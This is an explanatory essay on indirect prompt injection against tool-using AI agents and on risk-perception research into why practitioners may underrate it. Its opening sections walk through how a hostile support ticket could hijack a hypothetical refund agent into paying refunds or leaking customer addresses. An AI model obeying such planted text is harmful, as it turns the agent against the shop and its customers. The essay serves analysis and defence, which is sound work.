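# Why practitioners underestimate indirect attacks on tool-using AI agents

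## How an AI agent can be attacked through what it reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document, such as a web page, email or file. An AI agent retrieves the document while working for someone else and carries out the instructions. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the agent's user. The attack matters more now that many language models are tool-using agents, which can call software such as search, email or a code shell and act on the results.

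Practitioners (everyone who builds, deploys, secures or uses such an agent) together decide how much of this danger to accept. Some specialists think they misjudge it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the problem "isn't well understood, even by experienced web application developers". This is an impression from talking to other security professionals, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Testing it requires knowing how the attack works and what a correct estimate of the danger would be.

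### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program puts the user's task into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

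Loop & Retry's *How indirect prompt injection actually happens* (2026), a post on a software blog, starts with an agent that reads support tickets and can issue refunds. Suppose a shop uses such an agent to handle customer complaints. Twelve employees have access to it, and one of them asks it to clear the morning's queue. The model outputs a request to open the first ticket. The program fetches the ticket and adds its text, a customer's account of a broken parcel, to the end of the prompt. The model then outputs a request for the order record, and the program adds that to the prompt too. Next, the model outputs a call to the refund tool with an amount filled in, and the program pays the refund. When the queue is empty, the employee gets a short summary.

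At every pass, the model's next output depends on everything in the prompt, including the words that customers wrote. The shop wants this, since an agent that ignored the tickets would be useless. But each new prompt in Bolin's account begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a sentence from the third ticket is still present when the model handles the fortieth, unless the program has shortened the history. The developer may also see retrieved text only after the model has read it, or never look at it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that web search and some other tools run on Anthropic's servers, where one request can set off several searches and the results go back to the model before the developer's program receives a response.

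### Why the model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

Every item in a Codex prompt is labeled with a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But the labels sit in the same sequence as the text they describe. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts this with conventional software, which has isolated interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent keeps everything in one context, with separators between the parts. The labels also don't always show who wrote the text. In the loop that Anthropic documents, the developer's program returns tool results inside a message of the user type. The employee's order and the stranger's complaint therefore both arrive in user messages, and only an inner block marks the complaint as a tool's output.

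Developers try to train models to treat text differently depending on its label. OpenAI, for example, states in *Understanding prompt injections* that it trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. This training makes a model more likely to observe the distinction, but nothing else in the model enforces it.

The numbers inside the model also lack a firm mark separating instructions from data. A model first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional models use the same vector for a token wherever it occurs. The word "refund" in the employee's request and the word "refund" in a ticket start out identical, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text which one is part of an instruction. Zverev and colleagues built a variant that applies a fixed rotation to the vectors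 of all data tokens, which gives the model a mark that no outsider can type. On one standard benchmark, this lowered the average success rate of attacks from 46 percent to 28 percent.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly role labels affect a model's internal representation of text. They put identical passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then took messages from real conversations and relabelled the users' text as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave a probability of 76 to 88 percent that this text came from the user, and never more than 20 percent that it came from a tool. The way the text sounded affected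 the model's internal representation more than its label did. In 1,000 attempted attacks, the agent also obeyed far more often when the planted command registered as user text on the same measure. The four models are of middling size, and larger ones are left to future work, but the result fits the poor record of delimiters and warnings as protection.

David C concludes from the same facts that there may never be a complete fix, because a language model only predicts the next token, and that designers should think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The shop's agent becomes one when a stranger who isn't allowed to pay refunds gets the agent to pay one.

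### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would instead follow an instruction contained in the sentence. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the security company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection".

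Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program pastes them into a query and runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped to separate instructions from input in language models too, but a reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already had separate slots for them and was vulnerable anyway. Days after coining the term, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he could beat SQL injection and many other exploits but not this one. By April 2023 he had come to think this separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. David C finds that people with experience in web security assume from the name that the two problems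 are alike, which leads them to believe that a proper fix exists.

Goodside's demonstration is an example of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, who types the attack into the system's input. The usual aim is to extract the developer's hidden instructions or get around a rule about content.

In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent places the attack in content that the agent later retrieves. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced it to the literature in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the browser, and found that instructions on the page that the user couldn't see changed what the model did. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and described several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can leave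 it on a public page or in a code repository, or email it to a person whose assistant reads the inbox. An attacker can also trick people into pasting the text into the chat themselves, which falls between direct and indirect injection because the user enters text that the attacker wrote. CSC, the Isle of Man government's cyber security centre, adds support tickets to the usual list of carriers.

### Who can write to the support agent

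A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put input that the system will process. A trust boundary separates input whose author may give the system instructions from input whose author may not. Both are easy to identify for the shop. Suppose its agent reads order records and the courier's tracking pages as well as the tickets.

| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it | May the writer give orders? |
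|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer | Yes |
| Chat window | Twelve employees | Yes |
| Tickets and attachments | Anyone who finds the web form or the support address | No |
| Names and delivery notes in orders | Anyone who places an order | No |
| Tracking pages | The courier's staff and systems | No |

Twelve people can attack this agent directly. All of them have a login and a job to lose, and the shop knows their names. But practically anyone with an internet connection can attack it indirectly, and the ticket form alone is enough to let them do it. A practitioner who assesses security by asking who has access to the agent will count only the twelve people with logins.

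Loop & Retry divides the attack into placement, retrieval, interpretation and execution. In the shop's case, the attacker fills in the complaint form and adds text addressed to the agent somewhere a person would be unlikely to look. The program then retrieves the ticket, as designed. Up to this point nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has broken into anything. The attack now depends on whether the model treats the added text as part of the complaint or follows it as an instruction. If the model follows it, the refund tool executes a valid request from an authorised program. The agent has then been hijacked, meaning that it carries out an attacker's instruction while working for its user.

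The boundary in the table is clearer than the one the model has to keep. Customers have no authority to order a refund, but they may ask for one, and the agent's job is to act on such requests. Wang and colleagues call work like this context-dependent, because the agent must let what it reads influence its actions. A filter that removed every sentence resembling an instruction would also remove most honest complaints. Wang and colleagues found that many published defences score well on existing tests by suppressing this kind of input, and do worse on tasks that need it.

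A customer can also lie about a parcel, which is ordinary fraud and works on human staff too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats such deception and prompt injection as closely related. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what they should not. Its model is a human support worker who can give refunds. Employers expect customers to deceive such a worker sometimes, so they set fixed limits on what the worker can pay out, and the same limits can apply to an agent. OpenAI says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that does damage in the wrong circumstances. The shop cannot remove the source without refusing to take complaints, but it can restrict the sink by limiting the refunds the agent can give.

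How much a safeguard helps depends on what else the agent can do. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. A cap of fifty dollars per refund limits one kind of loss, but it doesn't stop the agent from looking up a customer's home address and sending it to a stranger in a reply. Rijo recounts that in 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the three conditions for this sort of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An ordinary customer service agent that reads order records and tickets and writes back to customers meets all three. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface. If the shop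 gave its agent a memory that lasted between sessions, text from a ticket could affect a different customer's case weeks later.

### What it would mean to underestimate this

The claim that practitioners underestimate indirect attacks can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Underestimating indirect attacks can mean that practitioners rate the danger below its measured size. Showing this requires both a rating and a measurement, and the measurement is hard to get. Laboratory tests yield an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The shop's expected loss also depends on how many people try and how much each success costs, which the tests don't measure. A low success rate is also easy to misread, because an attacker can try many times. If each planted ticket has an independent 1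 percent chance of working and an attacker files a hundred, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and shops may notice a flood of odd tickets, so the true probability could be higher or lower.

Underestimating can also mean rating indirect attacks below direct ones without good reason. Detecting this error requires a comparison between the two but no absolute measure of danger, so a survey that asks about "prompt injection" in general cannot reveal it. A developer is right to rank direct injection first for a public chatbot that has no tools and reads only what its user types. The same ranking would be hard to defend for the shop's agent. Even careful developers would make this mistake if they carried their correct judgement about the first kind of system over to the second.

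Finally, practitioners may say they are concerned but act as if they were not. Stated concern is common. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its first list for language-model applications in August 2023 and, by Rijo's account, kept it there in the November 2024 edition. A developer can agree with that ranking and still give the refund tool no limit. Detecting this gap requires looking at which permissions people grant, which confirmations they switch off, and what they ship. Even then, the gap may not come from anyone's beliefs about the risk. The employee who knows the risk may have no say over the agent's permissions, and the manager who does may have judged that the losses would be small.

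Several explanations could account for one or more of these errors. People judge risks partly by dread and by how well they think they understand them, and an attack that consists of a few lines of text may not feel like much of a threat. Another explanation is that practitioners have an incomplete mental model, or working picture of how a system behaves and who could attack it. A practitioner who learned about injection from chatbots may picture a hostile user at the keyboard and leave out everyone else who writes to the agent. The economic explanation is that the people who choose the safeguards are often not the ones harmed when safeguards are missing, as when the shop saves money on controls and the customer's address leaks. The opposing view is that practitioners who discount the danger are being reasonable, because attackers have so far done little damage compared with the value of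 agents' work, and strict controls would cost more than the losses they prevent.

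## What the study of risk perception says about hazards like this one

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) note that nuclear power often feels less safe than driving, even though car crashes kill and injure far more people every year. Psychologists have studied such gaps between perceived and actual risk since the 1970s. That work is the basis for suggesting that practitioners underrate indirect injection because it doesn't feel dangerous.

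### How researchers measure what a risk feels like

Most of this research follows the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers identify which qualities make a hazard feel risky. The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of the paradigm's founders, wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987) that it aims to understand and anticipate how the public responds to hazards.

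The psychometric method grew out of a disagreement about how to find out which risks people accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from historical data on risks and benefits, assuming that society had already reached a nearly optimal balance between the two by trial and error. Doubts about such assumptions led a group under Baruch Fischhoff to ask people directly, according to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. The group's 1978 study covered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated it in 2013 with as few changes as they could.

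Participants first rank the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They then give the least risky item a 10 and score the others in proportion, so an item that seems twice as risky gets a 20. A separate group scores the items' benefits in the same way and ignores the risks.

Everyone then rates all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The scales cover whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, and whether skill or diligence can prevent the harm. They also cover whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely death is if something goes wrong.

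The researchers average the answers into a table with a row for each of the 30 hazards and a column for each of the nine qualities. Then they calculate how closely each pair of columns moves together. Many pairs are strongly correlated. In the 2013 data, risks that were less known to the people exposed also tended to be less known to science (a correlation of 0.85), and more dreaded risks tended to be more lethal (0.75).

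Because the columns overlap so much, factor analysis can replace most of the nine with a few underlying dimensions. In the version that Fox-Glassman and Weber used, the first factor is the weighted sum of the nine columns that captures the most variation among the hazards. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. A column's correlation with a factor is called its loading. If each column has a variance of 1, the variance a factor explains is the sum of its nine squared loadings. This sum is 4.23 for the first factor, or 47 percent of the total variance of 9, and 3.31 for the second, or 37 percent.

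The loadings show what the factors mean. The scales for newness and control are reversed from the original questionnaire, so a high rating always has the meaning given in the first column.

| A high rating means that the risk is | Loading on factor 1 (unknown risk) | Loading on factor 2 (dread) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| New | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Unknown to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
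| Delayed in its effects | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Beyond personal control | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Likely to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The first factor, unknown risk, covers newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. The second, dread, covers severity, lack of control and potential for catastrophe. None of the nine scales measured whether people could see the hazard at work, but Slovic's group added a scale for this in later studies and found that invisibility is part of the unknown risk factor.

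The original participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. For the replication, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited people across the United States through an online labour market and kept the answers of 75. The two groups, 35 years apart, ranked the risks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). The factors have been less stable. In 1978 the first explained 59 percent of the variation and the second only 21 percent, and ratings of dread and catastrophe loaded slightly more on the first. Both samples are too small for a firm comparison, so the two-factor map is better used as a rough guide than for measurement.

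### Dread and unfamiliarity pull in different directions

Each hazard now has a position on both factors, and a regression can test how well these positions predict its risk score. For the 2013 data, Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × (unknown risk) + 4.36 × (dread)

The equation accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Dread made a hazard seem riskier, as one would expect. But the coefficient on unknown risk is negative, so less familiar and less understood hazards seemed safer.

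Popular accounts of risk perception can suggest that practitioners would be alarmed by indirect injection rather than underestimate it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, for instance, says that people fear a risk more when it is hard to understand, and more still when it is invisible. Indirect injection is only a few years old, it happens out of the user's sight, and even specialists disagree about whether a complete fix is possible.

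Two items from the replication show why the rule can fail. Participants thought people knew less about the risks of food colouring than about any of the other 29 items. They also rated it as one of the newest, with some of the most delayed effects. Yet it scored 17 for risk, level with contraceptives and food preservatives at the bottom of the list. Nuclear power was the newest item and scored 64, behind only handguns. The big difference was in dread, which participants rated at 5.28 out of 7 for nuclear power and 2.06 for food colouring. Newness may frighten people mainly when they already have some reason for dread. Two examples can't establish this, though, and the equation doesn't test for it.

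The combined factor may also hide a separate effect of newness. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, each step towards "new" added 14.4 points of perceived risk, while each step towards "unknown to the people exposed" subtracted 17.3. These estimates come from just 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, so they could easily change with a different list of hazards. The replication shows that a hazard can be unfamiliar, delayed and poorly understood without worrying people much, but it doesn't show that novelty is reassuring.

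### How people rate online hazards

Everything on the 1978 list can kill someone, whereas the worst that a hijacked support agent is likely to do is lose money or leak data. Studies of online hazards are therefore a closer match. van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues (2017), in *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, asked 436 students at British and American universities to rate 16 of them, along with two everyday activities for comparison. The students read a definition of each item and rated its risk, its benefit and the same nine qualities, all from 1 to 7. These are some of the averages:

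| Item | Perceived risk | Benefit | Severity | Dread | Familiarity (1 = new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.94 | 2.25 | 5.72 | 5.22 | 4.46 |
| Social engineering | 5.63 | 2.22 | 5.60 | 4.98 | 4.01 |
| Virus | 5.54 | 2.22 | 5.31 | 4.47 | 5.11 |
| Zero-day attack | 5.27 | 2.76 | 5.09 | 4.90 | 2.99 |
| Cookie | 3.39 | 4.13 | 3.34 | 2.76 | 4.41 |
| Browsing for information | 2.87 | 5.67 | 2.90 | 2.38 | 5.04 |

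Perceived risk follows severity closely throughout the table, but it doesn't follow newness. A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that the developers don't yet know about. The students rated it the newest of the 18 items and the least understood by science, but it ranked twelfth for risk. The ordinary virus, which they rated the most familiar, ranked fifth.

A statistical model that separated differences between hazards from differences between students gave a similar result. The coefficients were 0.42 for a hazard's severity, 0.11 for its catastrophic potential, and 0.02 for its newness, the last indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for a student's average dread across all hazards was negative, which seems to contradict the theory. Van Schaik and colleagues traced this to dread's overlap with severity and catastrophic potential. When they removed those two from the model, the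 coefficient became slightly positive. For online hazards, how bad the consequences would be seems to matter more than how much dread people feel.

The study is much less informative about behaviour. The same ratings explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variation in how often students said they used anti-virus and anti-spyware software. This result gives little reason to expect that a practitioner who came to feel indirect injection was serious would change the refund limit.

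Students are also not practitioners. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, 156 of them in IT. The workers rated the overall risk of seven hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, credential theft, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet, and generative AI. They also answered five questions about dread and four about unknown risk for each hazard.

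Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven hazards, yet workers rated it and internet browsing the least risky. They rated credential theft, identity theft and malware close to the top of the scale. For every hazard, workers who rated it higher on dread also tended to think it riskier. Ratings of unknown risk were only weakly linked to perceived risk, and for some hazards there was no significant link.

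Generative AI doesn't fit the apparent pattern that dread matters and unfamiliarity doesn't. It is high on both dread and unknown risk on Carbone and colleagues' map, so if dread makes hazards seem risky, it should have scored higher on perceived risk. Part of the answer is that the correlations compare different people's ratings of the same hazard. A worker who dreads AI more than a colleague does will probably also think it riskier, but that doesn't explain why AI's average risk rating is below malware's. Something else must lower the average. AI's usefulness is an obvious candidate, but the survey didn't ask about benefits.

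The wording of the question matters too. Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI as technology that creates text, images and videos, and gave ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples. Someone who considers an image generator fairly harmless has not given an opinion about an agent that reads strangers' messages and issues refunds.

### How easily examples come to mind

People also judge a hazard by how easily they can think of cases, a shortcut psychologists call availability. It often works because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when cases are memorable for other reasons.

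In the standard demonstration, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the researchers told college students and members of the League of Women Voters that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from each of 40 other causes. People mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed as many as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. The causes they overestimated were dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form.

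A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. With the true death rates held constant, the number of deaths a paper reported correlated with people's estimates at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warn against concluding that the papers caused the errors in people's estimates, since editors may also print what readers already find important.

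Indirect injection could be hard to remember because, unlike a stroke, it may go unnoticed. A refund that an attacker obtains from the shop's support agent may look like any other refund, and unless someone investigates, there is no incident to recall. The employee who runs the agent every morning instead remembers the queues it cleared without trouble. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar problem with driving. A driver who speeds and tailgates still completes trip after trip safely, and takes each one as evidence of skill.

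Their work on seat belts put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in 3.5 million trips and of a disabling injury at about one in 100,000, so skipping the belt on any one trip seemed reasonable. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death rises to about 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about 33 percent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered single trips, but the study did not check whether they went on to wear them. Practitioners who think about one ticket or one session at a time could underestimate cumulative risk in the same way as drivers who think about one trip.

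Past cases can also limit what people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they remembered as the largest they needed to worry about. If practitioners remember prompt injection only as a chatbot saying something silly, embarrassment may be the worst outcome they imagine.

Availability can also make people overestimate a risk. Discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, regardless of the evidence. Scientists who raised hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA in the 1970s soon regretted it, because the public came to treat those dangers as real. A security engineer who has watched ten demonstrations of hijacked agents may therefore overestimate the danger, while a colleague in sales who has seen none may underestimate it. Availability gives no reason to expect all practitioners to err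 in the same direction.

### Why a useful tool can seem safe

Unlike a virus or a phishing email, an agent is something its users want. Psychologists have proposed an affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by consulting their general feeling about it. If they like it, they rate the benefits high and the risks low. A shop whose support agent saves hours of work a day would then see the agent as safer, even though the hours saved don't affect what a hostile ticket can do.

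Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, describe the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit as a consistent finding across technologies from gene technology to nuclear energy. For the students' ratings of online hazards, van Schaik and colleagues found that benefit had no significant effect on perceived risk once their full model accounted for the other qualities, although the students rated browsing highest in benefit and lowest in risk.

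The older studies offer even less support. Fischhoff's group found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 items, and in the replication perceived benefit explained half a percent of the variation in perceived risk. However, averages may hide the effect, because people with opposite tendencies can cancel each other out. Slovic and colleagues cite work by Tiemann and Tiemann, who analysed people individually and found several patterns. Some people saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, while others thought the most beneficial activities were also among the riskiest.

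Another problem is that much of the evidence for feeling as the cause comes from studies that did not measure feeling. Researchers saw risk and benefit ratings move in opposite directions and inferred that a common emotion influenced both. In *Risk as affect*, Van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues tried to fill this gap for cybersecurity with two studies, of 63 and 233 people, that measured affect as well as perceived risk and benefit. They report that the affect heuristic influences how people perceive cybersecurity risks. This is the most direct support available for applying the idea to software, although it concerns internet users in general.

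Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 scenarios from a set of 71 about what AI might do, such as creating jobs or coming to regard humans as a threat. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. This pattern could arise because people who like AI find it safe, or because experts know more and are right, so the gap alone can't show which group is mistaken.

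### Optimism about oneself

People with optimism bias believe they are less at risk than comparable people, so they can consider a hazard serious and still expect it to harm someone else. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which the great majority of people considered themselves better than average drivers and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they used.

The Italian survey measured this among people similar to the practitioners in question. Carbone and colleagues asked the workers how much at risk they were from cybersecurity threats compared with others of their age and level of IT expertise, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2 (much more). Both groups rated themselves less at risk than their peers, and the IT staff did so more strongly. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is fairly large for a survey of this kind.

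The survey asked IT staff to compare themselves with people of equal expertise, so their greater knowledge can't explain why they rated themselves safer. They probably do face less risk than other people because they know more, and they also reported better security habits (d = 0.57), but a representative group can't on average be safer than its equals. The workers were volunteers from an online recruitment platform, so they may have been more careful than their peers, though this seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

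Carbone and colleagues suggest that technical competence and good habits create an illusion of control. In their analysis, self-rated expertise was associated with more protective behaviour and optimism bias with less, and the two effects were about the same size. They also sorted the workers into four profiles. IT staff were over-represented among the "under-concerned optimists", the group with the lowest ratings on both dread and unknown risk. The profiles overlap heavily, with an average silhouette score of about 0.1, where 1 means perfect separation, so they describe tendencies rather than distinct types of people.

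If the bias extends to agents, a developer could agree that indirect injection is a leading threat and still assume that their own prompt, model or customers make them an exception. That would help explain why developers can say they are concerned and still lack safeguards. The survey didn't cover agents, though, and confidence based on careful browsing habits may not carry over to a system that does the reading itself.

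### Where indirect injection would fall

Participants in these studies did not rate prompt injection, so its place on the map is inferred from its features and from ratings of other hazards.

An attack on the shop's support agent through a ticket would score high on unknown risk, because it is new, hard to see and poorly understood by the employees, and its effects may surface weeks later in the accounts. It would probably score low on dread, because the obvious loss is a refund of a few dozen dollars, nobody dies, and cases come one at a time. These scores would put it near food colouring, in the corner of the map where people in the replication saw the least risk.

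The shop chose to install the agent and can switch it off, and this voluntary use would lower the perceived risk further. Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. The figure itself deserves little trust, because later studies found that other qualities, such as familiarity and control, also affect what people accept. But involuntary hazards still seemed riskier than voluntary ones in both the replication and the students' ratings, after allowing for other qualities.

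A feeling of control probably works in the same direction, although the evidence is less consistent. An employee who can read the agent's summary and cancel a refund may feel in charge of it. Van Schaik and colleagues report that students perceived more risk when they felt less control over a hazard. In the replication's model with nine separate scales, however, the more controllable hazards seemed riskier. Feeling in control can also encourage precautions. Students who felt more in control of the danger from computer viruses used anti-virus software more often. A developer who feels in control of an agent might therefore worry less about injection and still set a refund limit.

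Low dread, few remembered cases, voluntary use, a feeling of control and obvious benefits could easily outweigh the alarm that novelty and invisibility might cause. These studies leave open whether they do. The explanation is also suspiciously flexible, because with this many qualities to choose from, someone could explain just as plausibly why practitioners would overestimate the attack.

The prediction changes if the agent has access to customers' addresses and card details and the developer thinks of injection as a way to steal them. The students rated identity theft the riskiest item, and the Italian workers rated it among the riskiest, so the developer might dread injection somewhat too. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Johnson and Tversky, who proposed that people respond to a new risk according to which known risks it resembles. Poisoned Tylenol capsules, for example, made people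 afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods that would have been just as easy to tamper with. By this reasoning, a developer's response to injection depends largely on which comparison first comes to mind. It could be SQL injection, which has a known fix, or social engineering, which the students rated fourth out of 18.

A single incident could also quickly change how practitioners see the risk. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the whole industry. Slovic and colleagues argue that people treat accidents as information about future trouble, so an accident can have consequences far out of proportion to its death toll. If one hijacked agent at a well-known company convinced practitioners that nobody understood these systems, perceived risk could rise sharply even if the underlying danger had not changed.

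The most serious doubt is whether dread explains experts' judgements. *Rating the Risks*, an earlier report from the same research programme, compared experts with three groups of laypeople on the 30 items. Among the students and the League members, ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted judgements of risk almost perfectly. The experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine qualities and followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to regard risk and expected deaths as the same thing. If security engineers think like these experts, dread has little to do with how they rate indirect injection, and the explanation applies mainly to users and managers.

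But the experts in that study could follow technical estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. Nothing comparable exists for indirect injection, where a shop may not know that an attack has happened. An engineer who rates a hazard by its recorded damage will rate it low if most of the damage goes unrecorded. Without good figures, experts have to use judgement, and Slovic and colleagues give several examples of it going badly wrong. In one, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

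Another example from risk perception research involves neither dread nor memorable disasters. Researchers showed students a diagram of six main causes of a car failing to start, plus a seventh category for "all other problems", and asked them to estimate how many of 100 failures belonged to each. A second group saw the diagram with three of the causes removed. The first group assigned about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". The second group should have assigned about 47 percent to account for the missing causes, but they assigned only about twice the first group's share and attributed most of the missing failures to the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. A developer whose diagram of possible attackers shows only people with logins could make the same mistake, even if they would find indirect injection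 frightening once someone pointed it out.

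## How developers of agents picture the attacker

Developers can guard only the inputs they recognise as a possible route for attack. Suppose the developer of the shop's support agent imagines an attacker as somebody typing into the chat window. The developer filters what employees type, hides the standing instructions and tests the agent by trying to talk it into misbehaving. But the developer lets tickets reach the model unchecked, because they think of a ticket as material for the agent to work on and don't consider the customer who wrote it a user.

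A developer who doesn't think of ticket writers as possible attackers could take injection very seriously and still only improve the filter on the chat window, which doesn't screen tickets. More fear of injection would not correct this mistake, although a bad incident might lead a developer who thinks injection is harmless to reconsider.

### What independent developers worry about

The most detailed evidence for this explanation comes from interviews with 28 people in China who build agents alone or in small teams, reported in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Such developers start their own projects and often share them directly with users through chat groups and social media. The researchers advertised on Rednote and WeChat and through personal contacts, and 80 people answered a screening survey. To qualify, a person had to have built at least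 one agent independently, outside a company or startup. The researchers invited 28 people, 20 of them recruited through Rednote, and all took part for a payment of about $50.

Of the 28 developers, 22 were under 36. Eight were students, and the rest included engineers, researchers, two teachers and a news worker. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Their agents served purposes such as education, healthcare, finance and emotional support. Thirteen developers had built their agents themselves or called a model directly, and eight used low-code platforms such as Coze and Dify, which let people assemble an agent with little programming.

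The interviews averaged about 40 minutes. Zhang and colleagues asked each developer about their own product, moving from general questions to specific ones. They didn't use technical terms until the developer had described the threats that came to mind, to avoid suggesting answers.

The developers mostly thought of the model saying something bad. Their concerns were about real harms, but none involved an attacker. One developer worried about wrong information in an educational product, and about copyright if users pasted in original work. Another feared that a child reading educational books might ask how to make a bomb and get an answer. Many also worried about hallucination, the model's tendency to make things up, which Zhang and colleagues consider a confusion between a model's limitations and security risks. Ten of the 28 developers restricted their agents to fixed workflows to keep them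 reliable.

Only one of the 28 interviewees brought up prompt injection without being asked, and compared it to traditional attacks on databases. Eight recognised that someone might attack their agent. Eleven did not know of risks such as reverse engineering (copying a model by studying it) or evasion (crafting inputs that a model will misjudge), even when the interviewer asked about them directly.

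Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to a user-centred way of thinking. Sixteen developers saw themselves as their users' peers, or their work as a passion or an experiment rather than formal production. They judged a risk by whether users would mind. One left out camera input, though it was technically feasible, because many users would refuse it. They also learned about risks from users. One asked users whether they thought the model leaked their private information, and another interviewed parents before building an agent for children.

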